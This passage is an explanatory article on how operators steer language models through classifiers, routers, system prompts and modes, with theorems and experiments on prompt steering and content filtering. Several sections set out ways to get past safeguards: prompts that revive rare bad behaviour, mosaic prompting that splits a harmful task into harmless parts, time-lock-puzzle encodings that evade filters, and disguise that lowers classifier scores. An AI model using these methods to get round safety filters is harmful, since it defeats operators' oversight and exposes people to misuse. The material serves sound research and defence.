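# Steering language models by classifying requests, rewriting prompts and switching modes

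## How a request is classified, rewritten and answered

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that run one as a chatbot or assistant, called operators, seldom give it a user's message exactly as typed. Software around the model may sort the message by topic or risk, add instructions and search results, and choose which of several models will answer. Operators do this partly to improve answers and partly to save money, since an easy question can go to a cheap model. They also do it for safety, because the methods that identify maths questions can also identify requests for help with a weapon, though they make mistakes with both.

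The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including text that the user did not write and may never see. The system prompt is the part the developer or operator places before the user's message. Usage varies, and Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), which describes the chatbot the company added to its search engine, calls the system prompt the "metaprompt" and uses "prompt" only for what the user types.

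### Why the prompt changes the answer

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score $s_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that puts nearly all the probability on the top token when it is low and spreads it out when it is high. The software draws a token at random from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new scores for the longer text. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia. A well-trained model puts most of the probability on Canberra and a little on Sydney, Melbourne and other cities, so random sampling will sometimes produce a wrong answer even though the model's top choice was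 right.

The scores depend on all the text so far. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and $x$ sits in every factor. That is why steering by prompt works at all: a different $x$ gives a different distribution over answers, with the model itself untouched. The change may be tiny, or may go in a direction nobody wanted. In a demonstration by Keskar and colleagues, one model continued the words "A knife" as a scene of terror when the label "Horror" stood in front of them, and as a four-star product review when the label was "Reviews".

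### The pipeline

Let $x$ now stand for the user's message as it arrives. A request classifier $c$ assigns it to a category, and so to a mode $m$. The classifier is usually a smaller model, or a probe that reads the main model's internal state. Then a prompt transformation $T_m$ (any change to the text before the model reads it) produces the prompt, and the model samples an answer:

$$m = c(x), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid T_m(x))$$

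The router chooses the model or mode based on the classification. An output check may inspect $y$ before the user sees it.

A mode is a named configuration of system prompt, model, reasoning setting and restrictions, and two modes can differ in any one of these. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two forms with different safeguards. If a mode also changes the model, $p$ changes along with $T$ and should strictly be written $p_m$. This change is easy to overlook when comparing modes, which leads to crediting the prompt with the effects of a different model.

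*vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source router that computes up to thirteen kinds of signal about a request. Keyword matching takes under a millisecond, while neural classifiers for topic, difficulty or attempted attack take 10 to 120 milliseconds. The operator combines the signals in rules built from AND, OR and NOT, and each rule has its own system prompt and pool of models. The "insert" method puts the rule's prompt before any existing system message, while "replace" discards the existing message, including any precautions the application's developer wrote into it.

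One of the signals detects jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model or its safeguards allow what they are meant to block. When a rule that uses this signal matches, Liu and colleagues' router can return a fixed refusal without calling any model. The refusal has the format of an ordinary answer, and arrives word by word if the client asked for streaming, so a user can't easily tell that no model processed the question.

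### One medical question, stage by stage

Suppose a user types, "My ferritin came back at 9. Should I be worried?" Ferritin is a protein that stores iron, and a reading that low is usually a sign of iron deficiency. The question is harmless and very common.

The router first extracts the message from the request. According to AIBrix, a project for running language models on server clusters, the router then classifies the text, selects the highest-priority rule that matches, rewrites the request and forwards it. The jailbreak detector should give this message a low score, and the topic classifier should label it medical. vLLM Semantic Router's *Category Configuration* gives an example of a medical category, with reasoning switched on and a set of add-on weights specialised for medicine.

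The system then adds instructions to the request. In the same documentation, the instructions for maths say that the model is a mathematics expert and should show its work. For a medical request, an operator might write: "You are a medical information assistant. Explain results in plain language, give the usual reference range, and state when to see a doctor." The model receives these instructions before the user's two short sentences. For Bing, Microsoft also sent the recent conversation and the top search results. The answer is sampled from $p(y \mid T_m(x))$, and the added instructions make it more likely, but not certain, that the answer will include a reference range and say when to see a doctor. Finally, the system may check the answer for unsupported claims or harmful content. Bing could use its classifiers to withhold an answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary web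 search.

A classification error affects every later stage. If the classifier labels the medical question "general", the example configuration answers it without the medical weights, the medical instructions or reasoning. In AIBrix's *vLLM Semantic Router* guide, an explicit request for step-by-step thinking triggers a rule that takes priority over every topic, so a patient could lose the medical prompt just by adding that request to a medical question.

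A system can also identify the topic correctly and still choose the wrong mode. vLLM's *Signal-Decision Driven Architecture* (2025) gives this as a reason for abandoning the project's earlier design, which classified requests only by subject and could not detect urgency, intent or difficulty. For example, a user who has had chest pain since this morning and a student revising for an exam may both ask medical questions, but they need different kinds of answers.

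Routers that sort requests by difficulty introduce their own errors. NVIDIA's *LLM Classifier Routing* documents a tool that sends each request to a "weak" or a "strong" model. The tool cautiously defaults to the strong model when the classifier fails or has low confidence. But it also has an option to stop classifying after the first confident result and keep using the model chosen then. With that option on, a conversation that opens with a trivial question about iron tablets could stay with the weak model when it turns to something serious.

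The safety classifier produces a false positive when it flags a harmless request, and a false negative when it fails to flag a request that it should. The system may refuse a flagged request or hand it to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. The ferritin question could realistically be a false positive, because Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists the interpretation of lab results among the everyday questions on which Claude Fable 5 had been falling back too often.

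Operators trade the two errors against each other by adjusting a threshold, and they can easily move it the wrong way. The vLLM Semantic Router documentation recommends a jailbreak threshold of 0.9 as "strict" for customer support and 0.5 as "relaxed" for code. But a detector flags fewer messages at 0.9 than at 0.5, so the "strict" setting lets more attacks through. The same page correctly states that lower values catch more attacks.

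### Who transforms the prompt

The operator writes $c$ and $T$, usually as a fixed system prompt, but can also reword the user's question. Microsoft (2024) describes "prompt enrichment" in the renamed Copilot in Bing, where a language model adds details to an ambiguous prompt and the revised version appears in the chat history. Not all products documented their rewriting this openly to users, and perhaps few did.

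Users also transform prompts by choosing how to write them. *Prompt engineering*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, suggests adding worked examples, putting instructions at the beginning or end, and writing the first words of the desired answer for the model to continue. None of this requires access to the model's internals.

An adversary has the same tools as a user but a different aim. The adversary typically disguises a request, replacing $x$ with some $x'$ that has the same meaning in a different form, and hopes that $c(x')$ is a harmless category or that the model's training to refuse does not extend to the new form. The classifier receives only $x'$, and anything the operator adds comes after the request has been disguised.

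The text also does not contain the sender's intent. Some requests are dual-use, meaning they could serve a beneficial or a harmful purpose. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors exploit this in biology by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A toxicologist and a poisoner could send exactly the same message, so no function of $x$ alone can distinguish them.

### Retraining and activation steering

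Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, and therefore changes $p$ for every prompt. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, show that this differs from prompting even when the text is the same. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 will predict 64 next. A model trained further on that same list does not immediately predict 64, though it will pick up the counting pattern if the sequence continues. Prompting uses $P(X \mid C)$, the distribution of text given the context $C$, while further training changes $P(X)$ itself.

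There is a bridge between the two, which Askell and colleagues call context distillation. They train a copy of the model, without the prompt, to match the distribution that the original has with the prompt in place, by minimising

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far the copy's distribution $p_\theta$ is from the original's. The copy then behaves much as if the prompt were always there, and the prompt no longer takes up space. Something may get lost on the way: people who compared the two preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which the researchers treat as weak evidence of a small loss.

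Activation steering changes a model's internal state while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri et al., 2019) introduced an early version. As *PatentTransformer-2* (2020) summarises it, a second model that recognises an attribute, such as a topic, supplies gradients that push the language model's hidden activations towards that attribute. This requires access to the model's internals, which a chatbot's users and most of its adversaries lack.

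Products combine these methods. For example, a reasoning mode may be a short addition to the prompt that triggers behaviour the model learned in training.

### Origins

The labels "Horror" and "Reviews" are control codes. Keskar and colleagues, at the software company Salesforce, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, starting each training sequence with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. The model learned what kind of text follows each code, so a user could steer it by choosing a code. Users were limited to the codes chosen before training. When Dathathri and colleagues wanted to compare methods on seven topics, they found matching codes for five and none for military matters or space. Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic, got a broader effect from ordinary prose. Two of them wrote fourteen fictional conversations,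 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, and placed these before the user's message to make a model "helpful, honest, and harmless". No conversation showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. The prompt made small models worse at programming, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with it.

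Modes reached a mass audience with Bing. Soon after its launch in February 2023, Microsoft's chatbot at times insulted users and expressed existential despair. In early March Microsoft added a choice of styles, which SiliconANGLE (2023) reported as an effort to counter this behavior. Microsoft offered "Precise" for shorter, search-like answers, "Creative" for longer and more descriptive ones, and "Balanced" in between. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge, wrote that the differences included "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models, different prompts", in a post quoted by OnMSFT (2023). (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of retraining.) The Decoder's *Bing Chat offers 100% GPT-4 in creative and precision modes* reports his later explanation that Balanced ran on a combination of models while the other two styles used only GPT-4. Search Engine Roundtable's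 *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* gives Parakhin's estimate of usage as 60 to 70% for Balanced, which was the default and the fastest style, and about 15% for each of the others.

### What each kind of evidence can test

A formal result applies to every classifier or transformation that meets its assumptions, including ones not yet built. It can prove that a certain kind of filter must fail on some input, but it doesn't show how often real users send such an input. Its assumptions may also not fit any deployed system.

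Controlled experiments can isolate one part of the pipeline. To test a system prompt, a researcher holds the model and the requests fixed, varies $T$, and samples many answers, because each answer is one draw from a distribution. Comparing Bing's styles would not isolate the prompt's effect, because the model and the prompt changed together.

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, searches for an $x$ that makes the system fail. Finding one proves that the system has a flaw, but finding none is weaker evidence that it has no flaws, and how much weaker depends on how hard and how cleverly the testers tried. For a related reason, Microsoft kept red teaming separate from measurement. Testers can find instances of harm, but users will have millions of different conversations. To estimate how often harm occurs, Microsoft's staff simulated conversations with Bing from templates and had GPT-4 label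 the results. They refined the labeling guidelines until GPT-4's labels agreed significantly with human labels.

Usage records contain the real mix of requests, which simulations lack. They can show how often a classifier flags a request or how many people change a setting. They don't include the answer that the other mode would have given, and they rarely show whether a flag was right. If fallbacks drop by half after an update, the classifier may be making fewer false positives or more false negatives, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone.

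Case reports describe single events, such as a user discovering that a product had altered a prompt without disclosure. They can prove that a deployed system did a particular thing, and some include the added text as evidence. Cases become public only when somebody notices them, so the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of cases.

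## What theory says about steering by prompt and filtering requests

Some theorems address how far changing the prompt can steer a model's answers while its weights stay fixed. Others address whether a filter that reads requests or answers can identify the harmful ones.

### Raising a rare behaviour

Training a model to refuse usually makes a bad answer rare without making it impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a prompt can make the rare answer common again. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

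$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $P_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $P_+$ a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. A scoring function rates text from −1 to +1 on some behaviour, such as politeness, and text from $P_-$ must have a negative average score whatever text comes before it. The components must also be distinguishable, meaning that on text drawn from $P_-$, the log-probability of each new sentence must be, on average, more than $\beta$ higher under $P_-$ than under $P_+$.

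The idea of the proof is Bayes' rule. Once the model has read a text $s$, the odds that it is continuing the ill-behaved component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

An attacker builds $s$ by sampling sentences from $P_-$. Each sentence multiplies the odds by roughly $e^{\beta}$, so after $n$ sentences they stand near $\alpha e^{\beta n}$, and exponential growth overtakes any fixed $\alpha$. To bring the model's average score within $\epsilon$ of the ill-behaved level, it is enough to write

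$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences. The logarithm is what makes this worrying. Take $\alpha = e^{-30}$, about one in ten trillion, with $\beta = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The formula gives 3.4, so four sentences will do. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

The usual countermeasures lengthen the attack but don't stop it. A protective system prompt increases the number of sentences the attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for $P_+$, which the attacker must also outweigh. If the operator samples $n$ answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs only $\frac{1}{\beta}\log n$ more sentences.

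Wolf and colleagues tried the construction on Llama 2 13B chat. They trained a copy to be disagreeable, then prompted the original with text sampled from the copy. About three sentences were enough to make the original disagreeable, and a protective prompt raised the number needed by about one. They estimated that $\beta$ was five times smaller for the model before safety training, so they conjectured that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

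The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the model is a mixture with an ill-behaved component, $P_-$. Any distribution can be split into two parts on paper, but nobody knows how to extract a real $P_-$ from a model, and the disagreeable copy is only a stand-in. The theorem also requires $P_-$ to stay bad under every possible prompt, which is a strong condition. Finally, it covers the model alone, without filters. The attack in the proof is a run of openly ill-behaved text, which a request classifier should easily flag, so the theorem is a better argument against relying on refusal training than against filters.

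### Which outputs a short prompt can reach

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) takes its question from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. The user can put at most $k$ tokens in front of a text they can't alter. The reachable set contains every output that some choice of those tokens makes the model rank first.

They measured this on three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, using fragments of Wikipedia and algorithms that search for a suitable prompt. With up to ten added tokens, they could make the model produce the actual next word at least 97% of the time. This is perhaps the least surprising figure, because the model often already ranks that word highly. For the model's 75 most likely next tokens, the figure was at least 85%. For targets spread evenly over the whole vocabulary, it fell to 46% on Falcon-7b.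 However, some of the least likely tokens became the top choice after four added tokens or fewer, and a token's initial rank was a poor predictor of how long a prompt it needed. These percentages are lower bounds, because a search can miss a prompt that exists.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit in the other direction, for a single attention layer. Attention is the step at which the tokens in a transformer (the architecture of most language models) exchange information. Each position's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens it can attend to. One can therefore split the output into a part from the fixed text and a part from the added prompt. To hit a target exactly, the prompt's part has to cancel whatever in the fixed text's part points away from the target. If $Y_\perp$ is that stray component at some position, the target is out of reach when

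$$\lVert Y_\perp \rVert > k\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest size allowed for a token's vector. Twice as many tokens can cancel twice as much.

Results for one attention layer and one output token don't necessarily carry over to a full language model writing a whole answer. A system prompt has to keep working over hundreds of tokens, and the theory is less favorable to short prompts at that length. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that if a model can't do a long task unprompted, a much shorter text prompt will, with high probability, not enable it to, because the prompt has little effect on the later part of the output. If the prompt is much longer than the task, the model tends to give the same answer to every query that has the same length and last token. Prompts whose length is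 proportional to the task's avoid both problems, at least for certain models and tasks.

Yu and colleagues also proved that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. They encode a logic puzzle in a model and a task so that a good enough prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. This hardness offers little protection against attackers, who don't need the best prompt. Bhargava and colleagues found adequate ones with ordinary search. Under another of the 2026 theorems, which matters more to operators, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to a prompt's length for its performance on them to carry over to new queries. An operator who tunes a thousand-token system prompt on twenty questions therefore has no guarantee that it will perform as well on other questions.

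### What a prompt can make a fixed model compute

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) studied prefixes, which are sequences of freely chosen vectors placed before the input at every layer. These vectors need not match any words. Prefixes are more powerful than text prompts, and every text prompt is equivalent to some prefix, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to text prompts.

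Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$, and let $A'_{i0}$ be the attention it pays to a prefix of one vector. With the prefix in place,

$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(1 - A'_{i0})$$

A prefix takes a share of a position's attention and reduces the attention to every other word by the same factor. If a position attends twice as much to one word as to another, no prefix can change that ratio within the layer. The prefix can only push the layer's output in a fixed direction, while retraining can change the ratios.

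Their experiments used very small models. They trained one to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy, then tried to teach it descending order. Retraining reached 85% accuracy on the new task, while a prefix reached 0%. Another model had learned four tasks and picked among them at random, with about 25% accuracy on each. A prefix could raise accuracy on any one of the four to 90% or more. With a prefix, a deeper model also reached 93% on a new task that combined two old ones (sort, then add one to each digit), but only 1% on a counting task that needed a new skill.

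Prompts can select and combine a model's existing abilities but are poor at creating new ones. Petrov and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks are evidence that safety training hides undesirable skills without removing them, which fits Wolf and colleagues' view that a bad component survives. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian theory to reach a similar limit. In their account, a prompt conditions a predictor that the training data has already shaped, and some target tasks require changing the weights.

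It is less clear how much this limit constrains large models. The equation holds within one layer, and Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix in one layer can change attention in the next. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed attention patterns in real language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. The prefixes still performed badly, which suggests that frozen attention is not the main reason for their poor performance.

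A later paper by the same three researchers, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), proves what looks like the opposite. With suitable fixed weights and the right prefix, one attention head can approximate any continuous function on a sphere. Each prefix vector mainly affects the output for inputs near one point, and with enough vectors, each affecting a small region, the head can approximate any smooth shape. The paper's upper bound on the prefix length needed grows as $\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $m$ the dimension of the sphere. At $m = 8$, the smallest dimension the theorem covers, the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by more than $10^{113}$. A shorter prefix may well suffice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

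Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, reconciles the two results by explaining that the universal construction never alters attention over the user's text and relies instead on attention to the prefix. In effect, the prefix encodes the whole function. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove a similar theorem for a one-layer network with random, untrained weights, so universality can't be evidence of anything the model learned.

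Users type words, however, which give them less control over the model. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^V$ ways to map a one-token question to a one-token answer, but a one-token prompt can select at most $V$ of them. For $V = 3$, that is 3 out of 27. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that longer text prompts can make one specially built transformer compute any computable function, but nobody has shown that a commercial chatbot is such a transformer.

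### Filters that judge meaning

A filter may check form, such as whether a text contains a listed word, or meaning, such as whether it explains how to commit a crime. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that filtering by meaning can't be made reliable.

Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. For example, if a harmful action is added to the end of an arbitrary computation, the combined program does harm exactly when the computation finishes, and no algorithm can always predict that. Since language models read and write programs, perfectly filtering out the harmful ones would be impossible. But Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply in practice, because real computers have finite memory and real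 messages have finite length. Even where it does apply, it rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A filter can still reject every program it can't analyse, though it will then block some harmless ones.

Their other theorem covers messages of limited length. Suppose that a model can apply any reversible encoding the user describes, and that an encoded harmful text counts as harmful whenever the recipient can decode it. An encoding can pair harmless-looking strings with harmful ones, so any harmless-looking output could be a harmful text in code. A filter that checks only the output, and has no information about which encodings the user knows, must therefore permit everything or nothing.

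The strict theorem from Glukhov and colleagues proves less than it seems to, because it treats any text that could be a secret code as harmful. A soup recipe could encode a weapon design, but it almost certainly doesn't if the user asked for soup. They acknowledge that the theorem no longer holds when a filter reads the request together with the answer, and they don't consider filters that read the model's internal state.

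### Splitting a task into harmless parts

The same researchers also describe mosaic prompting, which needs no encoding. They write a harmful output as $w = S(e_1, \dots, e_n)$, where the $e_i$ are parts and $S$ is the way they fit together. A malicious program, for instance, may consist of functions that ordinary software also contains. A user who knows $S$ can request each part in a separate conversation and combine them. Each request is harmless on its own, so a filter that judges one conversation at a time can classify every request correctly and still not prevent the user from obtaining $w$.

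Glukhov and colleagues largely accept the objection that a user who knows $S$ has already done the hard part. A model that supplies only single letters, for example, helps nobody, because a user must already have the harmful text to know which letters to request. The danger arises when the parts take skill to make but are easy to assemble, and they think one can only judge this case by case. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users. An operator who links requests by account can recover some of the missing context, but not if a user spreads the parts over several accounts or companies.

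### A filter weaker than the model

Request classifiers run on every message, so operators want them to use little compute. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on such filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a way of generating harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones.

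The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that the sender can make quickly but that take anyone else a set amount of computation to solve. The standard example is to compute

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq$$

with $p$ and $q$ prime. Someone who doesn't know $p$ and $q$ has to square $r$ over and over, $t$ times, and as far as anyone knows, extra computers don't help. The sender knows the primes and can first reduce the exponent modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. Take $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. The slow route takes ten squarings and ends at 16. The sender notes that $2^{10} = 1024$ leaves remainder 4 on division by 60, and computes $2^4 = 16$ at once. With $t$ in the billions and large primes, the sender's work hardly grows.

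Ball and colleagues combine the puzzle with the randomness in text generation. Software that samples text uses random bits to pick each word, and they designed a sampling method that lets a reader who knows the generator recover those bits from the finished text. The attacker encrypts a harmful request and locks the key in a puzzle. The result looks like random bits, so the attacker can use it to sample an ordinary-seeming message. The model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot statistically distinguish the message from an innocent one.

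Rewriting the prompt doesn't necessarily help. Ball and colleagues also prove that if a watermark (a hidden statistical mark that identifies a model's text) could survive a given kind of editing, a harmful message can survive a filter that makes the same kind of edits. Their theorem about filters on outputs relies on a rather special notion of harm, one revealed only by solving a puzzle.

Someone would have to build this model, since there is no reason for an ordinary chatbot to contain the decoder. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may seem contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that experts had regarded as a theoretical edge case. That example is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how large the risk is here. The theorem also covers only filters outside the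 model. A probe on the model's internal state could in principle read the request after the model has decoded it, but the proof doesn't establish whether this would work.

### From worst cases to error rates

The main objection to all the filtering theorems is that they concern the worst case. They prove that some attack succeeds, but not how much skill, time and money it would take against a particular product, so a filter can still be useful even if some attack gets past it. This objection is weaker against Wolf and colleagues, whose theorem includes the number of sentences an attack needs, which is low. It works well against Ball and colleagues, where the attacker needs a model that cooperates.

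Filters also have a problem that needs no clever attacker. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. (The rates are for illustration.) It catches 95 harmful requests and misses 5. It also flags 0.5% of 999,900 harmless requests, or about 5,000. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 5{,}000} \approx 1.9\%$$

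More than 98 of every 100 users the classifier flags did nothing wrong, even though both of its error rates are very low. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small fraction of them produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

If the false positive rate falls to 0.05% and the classifier still catches 95% of harmful requests, it flags about 500 harmless requests along with 95 harmful ones, so 16% of its flags are correct. Achieving this requires a better classifier, because raising the threshold on the old one would also make it catch fewer harmful requests.

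To see how much, suppose that the classifier gives every request a score. Let harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores the same curve with mean 4.22. A threshold of 2.58 then reproduces the original rates, and moving it gives the other rows:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
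|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 99 | 1 | about 29,000 | 0.3% |
| 2.58 | 95 | 5 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 3.29 | 82 | 18 | about 500 | 14% |

Catching four more harmful requests adds about 24,000 false positives, while sparing 4,500 harmless users lets 13 more harmful requests through. The best row depends on how much harm a missed request does and on what happens to flagged users. Falling back to a slightly weaker model 5,000 times may be tolerable where 5,000 refusals or suspended accounts would not be.

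The calculation assumes that harmful requests keep the scores they had when the operator measured the 95%, but attackers try to lower those scores. If disguise lowers every harmful score by two points, the middle threshold catches 36 harmful requests instead of 95. The total number of flags falls only from about 5,095 to 5,036, which an operator watching the daily count would probably take for noise.

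## Experiments on system prompts and trained modes

Wolf and colleagues' theorem concerns the most effective prompt an attacker could write, but operators mostly write plain prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or a list of topics to avoid. Controlled experiments show how much these plain prompts affect a model's behavior.

### Personas

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested the popular advice to tell a model that it is an expert. They used 162 personas, of which 112 were occupations and 50 were relationships such as "mother" or "friend". They tested each persona on 2,410 multiple-choice exam questions from 26 subjects, in four phrasings, using nine open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The control was the question by itself.

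Most personas made no measurable difference to accuracy compared with the control, a few lowered it, and none raised it significantly. Personas whose field matched the question's (a lawyer for a law question) raised accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points compared with personas from another field. Prompts that told the model whom it was talking to worked slightly better than prompts that assigned the model a role.

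Accuracy rises a lot if someone picks the best persona for each question after seeing which answers were right, but chance alone could produce a large gain. With four options per question, 162 blind guesses would almost certainly include the right one. When Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers to pick the persona in advance, the classifiers did little better than random selection, and for one of the models they did worse. This counts against routers that match a persona to the topic, as in the "mathematics expert" instructions in the vLLM documentation.

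Personas do change other aspects of a model's responses. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models a different set of 162 personas and included questions about beliefs and values. To control for the effect of wording, they also tried 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases on every model and dataset. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports better results for expert personas than Zheng and colleagues do, finding that they often helped or at least did no harm. But irrelevant details, such as a name or a colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. An operator who gives a chatbot a name and a backstory for branding may therefore be making it less accurate.

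### How far a prompt moves a model

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measured how far a system prompt can shift a model's apparent character. They tested six small models on 32 traits, such as agreeableness. The system prompt listed $k$ principles for or against a trait ("It's important to do a thorough job in your work"), and the researchers then asked the model, yes or no, whether some other statement was one it would make. The answers give a distribution $p$ of how strongly the model shows the trait, on a scale from 0 to 1. The steerability index for pushing the trait up is

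$$\gamma_k^+ = \frac{W(p,\hat p^+) - W(p_k^+,\hat p^+)}{W(\hat p^+,\hat p^-)}$$

where $p_k^+$ is the distribution after steering, and $\hat p^+$ and $\hat p^-$ belong to a model that always answers for the trait or always against it. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the effort needed to turn one distribution into another. To see how the index behaves, treat each distribution as a single point and suppose that a model starts at 0.8 on agreeableness. Pushing it up to 0.9 scores 0.1, and pushing it down to 0.3 scores 0.5.

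With a single principle in the prompt, Llama 3 8B moved an average of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. Granite 7B, an IBM model, moved only 0.05 and 0.16. The asymmetry is partly due to the models' starting points, because a model that starts at 0.8 has little room to move up. Adding principles usually moved a model further, but the effect levelled off and, for some models, occasionally reversed. Miehling and colleagues suggest that a defence against jailbreaks may be responsible, since a list of bad principles resembles an attack that fills the prompt with bad examples.

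Yes-or-no answers are a crude measure, so the researchers also looked at free text. Without steering, Llama 3 8B answered a question about starting arguments by explaining that it was a digital assistant. When steered with one principle about ignoring other people's needs, it answered that it loved to stir the pot.

Broad changes of manner like this are easier to produce than specific ones. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested control over language features and personality at several levels of detail, and performance fell steadily as the target became more specific. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025), people had five attempts to make a model rewrite a headline into a particular target headline, without using the target's new words. They mostly fell short with all five models. Bhargava and colleagues found short prompts for even unlikely outputs, but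 the findings are compatible because their prompts came from an automated search through arbitrary tokens and the model had to produce only one correct word.

### When the user contradicts the system prompt

A restriction in the system prompt is of little use if any user can cancel it. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models often gave the operator's and the user's text the same priority. At OpenAI, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the system prompt the highest priority, followed by the user's messages, then web pages and other tool outputs.

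The training data had two parts. The first covered instructions that fit together. A request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" was split into pieces at different priority levels, and the model learned to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. The second part covered instructions that conflict. The model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse where no other answer was possible. Resistance to users extracting the system prompt improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also became more likely to ignore or refuse some harmless requests.

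In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether commercial and open models put the system prompt's rules above the user's, using deliberately simple conflicts. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences and the user fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs of rules, putting each rule in the system prompt once and in the user's message once, which made 1,200 tests that a program could grade. Given one rule alone, the six models followed it 75 to 91% of the time. When the rules conflicted, they followed the system prompt's rule 9.6 to 45.8% of the time, depending on the model. Larger models were not reliably better, and GPT-4o mini did better on average than GPT-4o.

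Perhaps a user who asks for a short answer should get one, whatever the system prompt says about length. But even adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt only raised GPT-4o, the best of the six models, from 47% to 64% on the simpler tasks. Labelling the rules ("Constraint 1") and stating which one takes priority worked much better, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 20% to 77% and Llama 3.1 70B from 14% to 76%. The statement worked about as well in the user's message as in the system prompt, so these models evidently responded more to explicit wording than to its position.

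OpenAI's later training method defines the hierarchy more exactly. In Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, each role $i$, from the highest priority down, allows a set of answers $C_i$. The model should keep a running set of permitted answers:

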